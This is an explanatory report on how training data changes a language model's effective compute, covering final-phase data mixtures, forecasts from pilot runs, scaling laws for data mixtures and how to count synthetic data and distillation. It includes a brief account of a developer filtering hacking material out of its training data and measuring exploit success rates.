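The final phase added less than 4% to training compute, but it improved scores on GSM8K and DROP by as much as a more than eightfold increase in compute would have. The equivalent increase was about 2.3-fold on MMLU and smaller on WinoGrande. These figures include the effect of lowering the learning rate as well as the effect of the data, because a lower learning rate improves scores by itself and the larger models in the comparison hadn't had that benefit.

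Ai2 ran a control that separates the effect of new data from the effect of further training at a lower learning rate. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained one model on 50 billion more tokens of the original mixture and another on filtered web text with added mathematics, lowering the learning rate in both. On 200 GSM8K questions, the score was 28.5 at the start, 27.0 with the original mixture and 52.0 with the new one, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the new data. MMLU rose from 59.8 to 61.8 with the original mixture and to 62.3 with the new one, so most of that improvement did not depend on the new data.

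Even smaller amounts of data had a large effect. In one test, Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics. This took roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute, and raised the score on the 200 questions from 28.5 to 63.5. MMLU rose only from 59.8 to 60.1. The mathematics data included GSM8K's own training questions and copies of them with the numbers changed. The result therefore shows how little compute a model needs to learn a particular type of problem, and probably overstates its gain in mathematics generally.

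*Olmo 3* shows the trade-offs more clearly because Ai2 tried several final phases of 100 billion tokens each, compared with about 6 trillion for pretraining. One phase left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and another left out question-and-answer and instruction data.

| Final phase | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, non-science |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions and answers, no mathematics or code | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
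| More mathematics and code, no questions and answers | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Ai2's final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The first two mixtures differ by 33 points on mathematics and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on multiple-choice questions. The final mixture does almost as well as the better of the two in each column, so a balanced mixture avoids most of the trade-off. However, all six groups of tests improved when Ai2 added instructions and worked reasoning to an intermediate version without changing the total number of tokens.

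Leaked test material may account for part of some gains. While preparing Olmo 3, Ai2 found benchmark examples in several existing datasets, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples in sources such as Flan, a collection of instruction data. Removing the leaked material noticeably lowered the model's DROP score. OLMo 2's final phase also used Flan, after a different cleaning process, so leakage may have inflated its 20-point gain on DROP.

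### Removing dangerous material

Developers can also use the data mixture to limit a capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data but kept ordinary coding tasks. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed the material in both mid-training and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it completes successfully.

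Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%.

The failure rate doubled, but most of the ability remained. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, the previous model, solved only 33.3%. K3.1 Pro had much more training, so comparing it with K3 doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, removing the material took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This may be partly because finding and exploiting flaws relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot had not set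 out to teach hacking either. Maier writes that the ability came from broad coding data and some security tasks.

The two versions probably used nearly the same training compute, although Moonshot did not publish the figures. It also did not publish how scores on this test rise with compute, so the 9.5-point drop can't be converted into a data multiplier.

Filtering is less useful if someone can easily restore the capability, and the OLMo 2 experiment shows that a targeted improvement can take as few as 576 million tokens. However, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes that filtering hazardous biology text from the pretraining data of open-weight models builds in safeguards that resist tampering. The two findings are compatible because OLMo 2 had already been trained on a good deal of mathematics and needed only to learn how to apply it to school problems, whereas a model that has never been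 trained on a subject has to learn the subject itself.

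## Can small pilot runs predict the gain before the full run?

Small pilot runs usually show which of two corpora is better. They are less reliable for predicting how large the gain will be at full scale, and even less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular capability. Forecasts of loss are often within 1% of the result, but in a very large run an error of half a percent can change the estimated data multiplier by more than a factor of two in either direction.

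A ranking succeeds if the corpus that performs best in the pilot runs also performs best in the full run. A forecast of the size of the gain succeeds if the predicted multiplier is close enough to the measured one for its intended use. Under a fourfold testing rule, a 1.2-fold error matters little, but a threefold error matters a great deal. A capability forecast succeeds if the model reaches a stated score, such as solving half the problems in a hacking test, at roughly the predicted amount of compute.

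### Choosing the better corpus

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built *DataDecide*, the most extensive open set of models for testing whether small pilot runs predict the gain from a full run. It has 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora include C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, along with versions that were filtered differently or left out code, mathematics or Reddit. At 100 tokens per parameter, each of the largest models took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The whole project used roughly 820,000 GPU hours.

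The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the corpus with the higher average on the ten OLMES benchmarks at a small model size also had the higher average at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would be right half the time. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, and training each model of that size took about a fiftieth of the compute needed for a 1-billion-parameter model. A developer could try all 25 corpora at the smaller size with about half the compute of one full run.

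That still leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order, though some of these mistakes probably matter little. For some corpora, the scores of the largest models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points, so a close pair may have no clear winner.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating them. None gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing models of one size. This is a little surprising, because curves for different corpora can cross, as Ardalani and colleagues found, and a comparison at one size can't predict a crossing. Magnusson and colleagues' curves often crossed too, though it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation can predict a crossing in principle, but it adds errors of its own, which seem to have cancelled the benefit over this range.

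The accuracy of these predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute were enough to rank the corpora fairly well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the target runs themselves predicted the ranking much better than guessing.

Replacing accuracy with the probability that the small model assigns to the correct answer also helped. That probability can rise while the model is still choosing the wrong answer. With this measure, more than 80% of data choices were right on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, using only 0.01% of the target compute. This is about the compute needed to train a model with 10 million parameters.

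### Why the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this comparison can mislead because a developer will tune the full run to whichever corpus it chooses. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using two similar, ordinary learning rates. DCLM had the better loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the deduplicated version did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

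A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on held-out text is approximately:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

Here a is larger when a step that improves the model on its training text also improves it on the held-out text. The c term corrects for curvature, because a long step can overshoot and lose part of the gain. Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and c = 10, while corpus B has a = 0.9 and c = 6. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06. The order reverses at η = 0.05, so which corpus looks better depends on η.

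Tuning every pilot run separately would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues suggest training the pilots with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the curvature term almost disappear. They tested this in more than 20,000 training runs on 23 corpora, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation between the pilots and the target models was below 0.75 with the usual learning rates and above 0.92 with rates below 10⁻⁴. They also prove that, with a low enough learning rate, the order of two datasets carries over from pilot to target for random-feature models, a much simplified kind of neural network.

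The method has some gaps. Every run used each token only once, so the results don't cover filters so strict that the developer has to repeat text. A model trained at a very low learning rate also learns little, so the difference in loss between two corpora is a poor guide to the size of the gain, even if it correctly shows which corpus is better. The largest target models in either study used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 700,000 times larger.

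### Extrapolating a ladder of pilot runs

A developer can forecast the gain by fitting a loss curve to pilot models of increasing size on each corpus and extending both curves to the planned budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends keeping some pilot sizes out of the fit to test it, repeating runs with different seeds, and looking for a trend in the errors. A trend suggests that the curve's slope or floor is changing, and finding this out before the full run takes much less compute than finding it out afterward.

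The forecast gets less certain as the full run gets larger relative to the pilots. If the fitted exponent is 10% too high, a run k times the size of the pilots would need k^0.1 times as much compute to match its forecast. That factor is 1.26 for a run ten times as large, 2 for a thousand times and 4 for a million times.

The loss floor, E, is harder to estimate from pilot runs because small models are still far above it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent ladders, each with 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Extrapolation worked across one order of magnitude. Beyond that, curves that had agreed closely near the data diverged because their estimates of E were very different. If a developer compares two corpora at scales far beyond the pilots, the result may therefore depend almost entirely on two unreliable estimates of E.

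*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports a similar problem in four ladders from earlier research. Many combinations of constants fit the pilot runs almost equally well but gave widely different forecasts at larger scales. The paper offers an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest forecasts among these near-best fits, so that a developer can give a range instead of a single number. The range still assumes that the formula is right, though, and doesn't allow for the curve having a different shape.

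Some forecasts have nevertheless been very accurate. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a page about a family of open models from the Marin team, the team registered a forecast of the final loss before training its largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast came from runs using 300 times less compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of it. This is consistent with the pessimistic results from tiny models, because Delphi's smallest budget was 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20 times what a compute-optimal model with 34 million parameters needs. But this is one success with one recipe, and estimating a data multiplier requires a good curve for each of two corpora.

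The choice of formula also matters. *Predictable Scale* (2025) tests a more flexible scaling law, Farseer, on six larger or otherwise untested combinations of model and dataset size. The largest model had 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the scale of the pilots. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) later used another formula to predict 112 of the most compute-intensive Farseer runs from the less intensive ones, with an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla formula did worst on the runs near the compute-optimal ratio, where its error was 3.47%.

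Forecasting gets easier once the full run is under way. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. By then, the developer is partly measuring the gain instead of forecasting it.

### How much compute a small error in loss represents

Loss falls slowly in large runs, so the same percentage error in loss corresponds to more compute as runs get larger. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla constants and assumes a 0.5% error in the forecast loss.

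| Training compute | Loss | Error in equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.31 | About 1.14-fold |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.97 | About 1.4-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.88 | More than twofold |

At 10²⁶ FLOP, if the forecast multiplier is 4, the true one could be below 2 or above 8. Even at 10²¹ FLOP, an error of 2.68%, the Chinchilla formula's average in the Farseer test, changes the multiplier by about a factor of two. These figures count the error in only one curve. If the formula has the wrong curvature for both corpora, the errors may partly cancel in the ratio, but if the errors come from noise in the pilot runs, the second curve adds to the uncertainty.

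### Forecasting a new mixture

A ladder for every possible mixture would take far too many runs. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual shortcut: train small or medium-sized models on a varied sample of mixtures, then fit a formula that predicts the loss on each kind of text from the shares of the sources. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added model size and token count to such a formula. Their simpler version is:

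L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁ to h_k are the shares of the k sources, and C and γ set how much each source helps with the test text. A second version, called the joint law, also lets A and B depend on the mixture.

A simpler law and a joint law were both fitted to pilot models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources. Both laws were then tested on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The simpler law's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on GitHub code from 1.17% to 2.51%. The 7-billion-parameter run used about 16 times as much compute as the largest pilot run.

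The pilot runs together used 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run. Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 different mixtures were enough for a good fit, compared with 20 to 60 at each model size in the main experiment. The compute used for pilot runs would also matter less to a developer planning a far larger run.

The formula did help them choose a mixture. They picked one to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality instruction data, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. That model scored 37% on MMLU, while one trained on the sources' standard shares scored 25%, no better than guessing among four answers. On most other benchmarks, the two models scored within a point or two of each other.

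In the simpler version of the law, the mixture changes only the loss floor, so the better mixture's multiplier grows with the budget. In the joint version, the better mixture's lead in loss can also change with model size and token count. On the larger language models, the average error was 1.39% for the simpler version and 1.30% for the joint one. These tests therefore give little reason to prefer either, although the two could give very different multipliers at 10²⁶ FLOP.

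Both versions are also smooth, so they can't represent the sudden jumps in knowledge that Gu and colleagues found when a source's share of the training data passed a threshold. And both assume an unlimited supply of fresh text from each source.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, dealt with repeated text. They took 3.7 trillion deduplicated tokens of English web pages, sorted the pages into six bands by quality score, and made mixtures that drew more heavily on the better bands. The more a mixture favoured the top 5% of pages, the more often it had to repeat them. The formula estimates how much information the model gains by adding up this quantity for each band d:

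f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

M_d is the number of distinct tokens from the band, R_d is how often they appear on average, and K is the total number of training tokens. The last factor levels off as R_d rises, sooner for larger models, which have a higher λ. The weight f_d is the value of a token in that band. In the fit, each band's tokens are worth about 40% as much as those in the band above, so a fresh token from the top 5% of pages counts as much as about 2.5 from the next 15%.

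Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs of models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used it to predict the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens, including some trained on new mixtures. The average error was 0.15% and the maximum was 0.96%. An ordinary power law fitted to small runs predicted too low a loss for larger ones because it did not account for repetition.

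Predicting the differences between mixtures was harder. For 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, so the predictions accounted for only about 58% of the variation. Because mixtures differ only slightly in loss, even a small percentage error in the predicted loss may be large compared with those differences. Under the fitted formula, the maximum error of 0.96% is equivalent to about 24% more or less information.

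The formula also gives a different best mixture for each model size. With 500 billion training tokens and a source of the same size, the top band's best share is 62% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 50% for one with 7 billion. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that larger models do better with looser filters. Other work on scarce text is still at small scale. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tests its predictions on held-out models with 539 and 936 million parameters, and describes its law as a summary of observed training rather than a derivation of the best mixture from first principles.

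### Scoring a corpus without training on it

Inspecting a new corpus to give it a quality score, then putting that score into a scaling law, would take even less compute. Liu and colleagues come close to this, since their fitted weights apply to new mixtures without more training. But they fitted the weights for quality bands in one web corpus, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for books or synthetic textbooks.

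Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, made an early attempt at a more general score. They replaced the token count D with a number of "effective training tokens":

D_q = D × e^(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

The study measured diversity by compressing the text with gzip, a standard compression program, because repetitive text compresses more. It scored text as more synthetic when an existing language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, could predict it more easily. The study trained more than 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on random, selected and synthetic text. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks.

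That correlation is for the same data used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula would work on a new corpus. Some of the correlation probably comes from model size, because the largest models had 60 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The constants are a stronger reason for doubt. Chang and colleagues estimated c₁ as −12.8, which means that less diverse text gets a higher score. If two corpora have equal length and syntheticity, but one compresses to a third of its size and the other to two fifths, the first would count as having 2.3 times as many effective tokens because it is more repetitive. The score could therefore favor boilerplate in web pages. The constant is probably negative because the synthetic text in the experiment was the least diverse, so the fit may have attributed the benefits of rewriting to low diversity.

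Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, took a more controlled approach. They added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean text and lower for worse text, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

They knew Q in advance because they damaged the text themselves. They replaced half the tokens with random ones in a chosen share of documents from C4. Damaging a quarter of the documents, for example, gave a Q of 0.75. They trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of damage, three times each. They also ran a similar experiment on translation. For language modelling, they estimated β as 0.396 and γ as 0.401.

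D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so D tokens of quality Q are worth D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. The ratio γ/β is about 1, which makes this roughly D × Q. If half the documents are damaged, the corpus is worth about half as much, as though the damaged documents were useless. The ratio is clearly below 1 only for translation, where it is about 0.7. Subramanyam and colleagues take their low values of γ as evidence that models are robust to moderate damage, but the number of effective tokens depends on γ/β, not on γ alone.

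The formula was close at the two smaller dataset sizes but underestimates the harm from bad text at the largest. With 10 billion tokens, damaging half the documents raised the loss by 0.087 on average, while the fitted formula gives only 0.050. The harm therefore faded more slowly as the dataset grew than the formula implies, and a developer who extrapolated the formula to larger datasets might underestimate the benefit of cleaning. Each task also used only one model size, so the experiments don't test how quality interacts with model size.

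These experiments also support the warning about pilots with very low learning rates. When Subramanyam and colleagues lowered the rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, their estimate of γ fell from 0.396 to 0.037. A pilot at the lower rate could still rank two corpora correctly, but it would greatly understate how much quality matters in a normal run.

For real corpora, they propose choosing a trusted reference set, measuring signs of poor quality, and combining those measurements with weights to get Q. They did not test this procedure. The weights would come from judgement or from preliminary experiments, which would themselves be pilot runs.

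Random tokens are also a poor model of how real corpora differ. A clean page can still be irrelevant to a task. FineWeb-Edu is better than C4 on MMLU but slightly worse on HellaSwag, and no single value of Q can represent both results.

### Predicting a capability

Magnusson and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two steps, first loss and then accuracy, as the Apple researchers did. They fitted curves to all their models below 1 billion parameters and used the curves to predict the scores of their largest models. The five best versions of the method were off by about 3 percentage points on average, and three others were off by 17, 42 and 65 points. The largest pilots had used more than 40% of the target's compute, so these forecasts covered less than a 2.5-fold increase in compute.

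A three-point error in a predicted score can mean a large error in the compute predicted to reach that score. If scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the model reaches the chosen score at half or twice the predicted compute. If scores rise by only 4 points, the compute prediction is off by a factor of almost six.

A new corpus makes it harder to predict task loss from text loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the curve linking the two depends on the training corpus. A conversion fitted on the old corpus may therefore fail on the new one even if the text loss forecast is perfect, and the developer has to refit it with pilots trained on the new text. Pretraining pilots also leave out any final training phase on selected data, such as the one that greatly improved OLMo 2's performance on school mathematics.

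Most public tests of these forecasts use multiple-choice questions, where even a weak model gives some probability to the right answer. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that the choice of intermediate measure is not obvious when a model has to write working code or produce an exact answer. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as Moonshot's test of whether Kimi could exploit software flaws, often have this form.

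When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability assigned to the correct solution, the accuracy of predicting the better corpus for two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks. FriendliAI describes forecasts of Delphi's results on MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and GSM8K, but the 0.2% error applies only to the forecast of Delphi's loss.

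Another approach is to predict the best score that a given amount of compute is likely to allow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an upper boundary to the scores of existing models after post-training, with a calibration error of 2.2% on models outside the fit. The boundary is a useful guide to what developers can currently achieve with that compute. But calibration only measures how many models fall below the boundary, so it doesn't show how far a particular model's score will be from it. The boundary also depends on pretraining compute alone, so an unusually good new corpus could produce a model above it.

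The table summarises the public evidence. "Range" is the target model's compute divided by the largest pilot's compute. For Delphi, it is the published figure.

| Forecast | Source | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two corpora | Magnusson and colleagues | About 50x | About 20% of pairs wrong |
| Ranking of 23 corpora, low learning rate | Wang and colleagues | Up to about 60x | Rank correlation above 0.92 |
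| Loss, one recipe | FriendliAI | 300x | 0.2%, one run |
| Loss, one recipe | *Predictable Scale* | More than 10x | 0.5% on average |
| Loss, new mixture | Shukor and colleagues | About 16x | 0.3% to 4.5%, depending on the text |
| Loss, new mixture with repetition | Liu and colleagues | About 23x | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| Loss on a new real corpus from a quality score | Subramanyam and colleagues | Not tested | Unknown |
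| Multiple-choice benchmark scores | Magnusson and colleagues | About 2.3x | About 3 points on average |

Wang and colleagues write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small models to choose training data. The companies mostly keep their forecasts private, along with any record of how the finished models compared with them. Their pilots may be much larger than the public ones, and their forecasts better as a result, but outsiders can't check.

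## How should synthetic data and distillation be counted?

A model trained on synthetic text has the effective compute its performance implies, regardless of how the text was produced. The data multiplier is harder to determine because another model did some of the computation behind the result. In published experiments, adding rewritten pages to unfiltered or lightly filtered web text let models reach the same result with 5 to 10 times less training. Counting the compute used to write those pages can reduce this multiplier by more than half, and counting the training of the model that wrote them can reduce it to below 1.

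### Where the information comes from

The teacher is the model that writes or scores the text, and the student is the model that trains on it. There are three main ways to use a teacher.

In rephrasing, the teacher rewrites an existing web page, for example as an encyclopedia article, a table or a set of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the page, so mainly their form is new to the student. The new form can make the facts easier to learn, even when a model rephrases the text for itself. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got better at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

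A teacher can also generate new text, such as a textbook chapter or a mathematics problem, from a short prompt. The facts in this text come from the teacher's parameters, and so from the text it trained on. The student learns facts that its own corpus lacks, along with the teacher's errors. If a program checks the answers to generated problems, the check adds information that the teacher didn't have.

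In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model. The teacher can provide the probability it assigned to every possible next token, while ordinary text shows only which token came next. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* also uses the term for training on the teacher's written answers, including its intermediate reasoning. All the new information comes from the teacher, though people may write the questions.

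### Three bills for one student

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 10²³ FLOP on text that a teacher model generated using 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP. The student performs as well as a model trained on the old corpus with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher is used for ten such projects, so the developer attributes a tenth of the teacher's training compute to each.

| What the bill includes | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier |
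|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 10²³ | 5 |
| Student's training and text generation | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| Both, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.12 × 10²⁴ | 0.45 |

The student's effective compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP in every row, because it depends only on performance.

Counting only the student's training compute is appropriate for comparing existing corpora or predicting what someone could do after downloading the text. Including the compute used to generate the text helps a developer decide whether to generate it at all, and gives a net multiplier like the one for deduplication.

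Including the teacher's training compute shows how much compute it would take to reproduce the result from scratch. But the multiplier depends heavily on the share of that compute assigned to the student. In this example the multiplier is 1 if the share is 3.8%, so distillation saves compute only if at least 27 similar projects use the teacher. When the first student is trained, nobody can know how many projects eventually will.

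Epoch AI gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's compute makes this look like a gain of more than thirtyfold. If the teacher had been trained only to produce DistilBERT, the two together would have used 103% of the teacher's compute to produce a model slightly worse than the teacher.

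For legal thresholds, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting all the compute a developer uses in developing the final system, including all the compute used to train a teacher model. Otherwise, they argue, developers can use a "distillation loophole" to understate the resources used to develop a model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to help train it.

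Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that are openly available at no charge, partly because records of how people made them are often poor. They suggest an exception for teachers that the developer itself released shortly before, which would still count. The student in the table would therefore count as 1.012 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, if its developer had trained the teacher privately, but as 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the developer had downloaded the same teacher. This 84-fold difference may be sensible in a rule about developers' resources, but the student's capabilities are the same in both cases.

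### How much generation adds

Let N_S and N_T be the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, D the number of training tokens, and s the share of those tokens that the teacher wrote. With the usual 2N_T operations to generate a token and 6N_S to train on one:

generation compute / student's training compute ≈ (2 × N_T × s × D) / (6 × N_S × D) = s × N_T / (3 × N_S)

D cancels out, so a longer run doesn't reduce the teacher's compute relative to the student's unless the student trains on the same text more than once. For rephrasing, the teacher also has to process each original page, which roughly doubles its compute if the page and the rewrite are about the same length.

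Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) provide values for this formula in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. They measured loss on Wikitext and 14 kinds of English text from the Pile.

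At "larger data budgets", training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse, and a mixture with one-third textbook-style text did better than web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

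For a student with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives (1/3) × 7/3, or about 0.78, so writing the text takes about 78% as much compute as training the student. Reading the source pages brings the total to about 156%. Counting this compute lowers the 5-to-10-fold speed-up to a net multiplier of about 2 to 4. For a student with 70 billion parameters, the same teacher would add only about 2%, so the teacher's compute matters much more in small experiments than in large runs.

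The gain also looks large for two other reasons. Unfiltered web text is a weak baseline, and some of the benefit might disappear against a well-filtered corpus. The main comparison across token budgets also keeps the student at 1 billion parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, a developer using plain web text would need less than 5 to 10 times the compute to catch up if they trained a larger model instead of adding more tokens.

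### Separating rewriting from better source pages

*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports a similar speed-up with larger models. DatologyAI sells data curation and was testing its own product, the BeyondWeb method of rephrasing. The company trained students with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. The BeyondWeb student scored 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, and 61.1% for one trained on a mixture of RedPajama and Nvidia's synthetic text.

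The student trained on BeyondWeb passed the RedPajama student's final score after 23.2 billion tokens and the Nvidia mixture student's after 66.2 billion. These are speed-ups of 7.7x and 2.7x, excluding the compute used to generate the synthetic data. The baselines used about 22 tokens per parameter, which is close to compute-optimal, so a larger model would not have helped them much.

However, DatologyAI rewrote pages that it had already selected for quality, while the baselines contained random RedPajama pages. A smaller test separates the two effects. Students with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality web text and half of them one of the following:

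| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same high-quality pages again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality pages | 45.6% |
| Low-quality pages, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The same high-quality pages, rephrased | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the high-quality pages instead of repeating them added 3.7 points, while starting from high-quality rather than low-quality pages added only 0.6. So most of the gain in this test came from the rephrasing.

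DatologyAI also compared plain summaries of web pages with Cosmopedia, a corpus of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger teacher model generated from topic prompts. Student models trained on either one scored about 47%. This suggests much of the benefit of generated textbooks comes from packing more information into each token, which a summary can do without a teacher able to supply facts about the subject.

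### Small teachers and scarce text

If packing information is what matters, a small teacher may be enough, and a smaller teacher needs less compute to generate the data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested this with 1.2-billion-parameter students trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half high-quality web pages. The average over 12 benchmarks was 13.8 for DCLM, the best web corpus they tried. It was 15.3 when a 1-billion-parameter teacher had turned pages into mathematics problems, and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter teacher.

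By the formula above, generation adds about 14% to the student's compute with the small teacher and 375% with the large one, excluding the compute used to read the source pages. The student trained on the large teacher's data scored slightly lower. Kang and colleagues also found that rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter teacher were consistently better than those from a 3-billion one, but that rewrites from a 70-billion one were no better than the 8-billion teacher's.

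Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to write FinePhrase, a corpus of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. REWIRE, an earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, took about 352,000 GPU hours. The best FinePhrase format scored 17.2, which is 3.4 points above DCLM. The main comparisons use a single training budget, so they can't be converted into a compute multiplier.

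Kim and colleagues measured how much synthetic data reduces the need for real text, which is easy to confuse with a compute multiplier. They tested how low the loss of a 300-million-parameter student could go with unlimited training but only 200 million tokens of real web text. Adding 32 rephrasings of every document lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that a student without rephrasings would need 1.48 times as much real text to match this. Joining related pieces into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised that factor to between 1.64 and 1.80.

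These savings are in text, not compute. Rephrasing each of 164,000 documents 32 times, at an average of 708 tokens per rephrasing, produces about 3.7 billion tokens. Generating them with the study's 8-billion-parameter teacher takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 160 times as much as one pass of the student over the real text. That could be worthwhile when text is scarce, but entering 1.48 as a data multiplier in an effective-compute calculation would be a mistake.

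### Distillation with and without the teacher's training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the strict form of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on C4. With the usual approximations, their compute bill is:

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

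D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The middle term is the compute used to run the teacher to score the student's training text, and the last is the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues included or excluded each of these two terms and found the best student under each way of counting compute.

When total compute included the teacher's training, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained normally with the same total compute. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss up to some compute budget, which was larger for larger students. Beyond that budget, normal training caught up. The multiplier from distillation therefore shrinks towards 1 as the student's training gets longer, even if the teacher's compute isn't counted.

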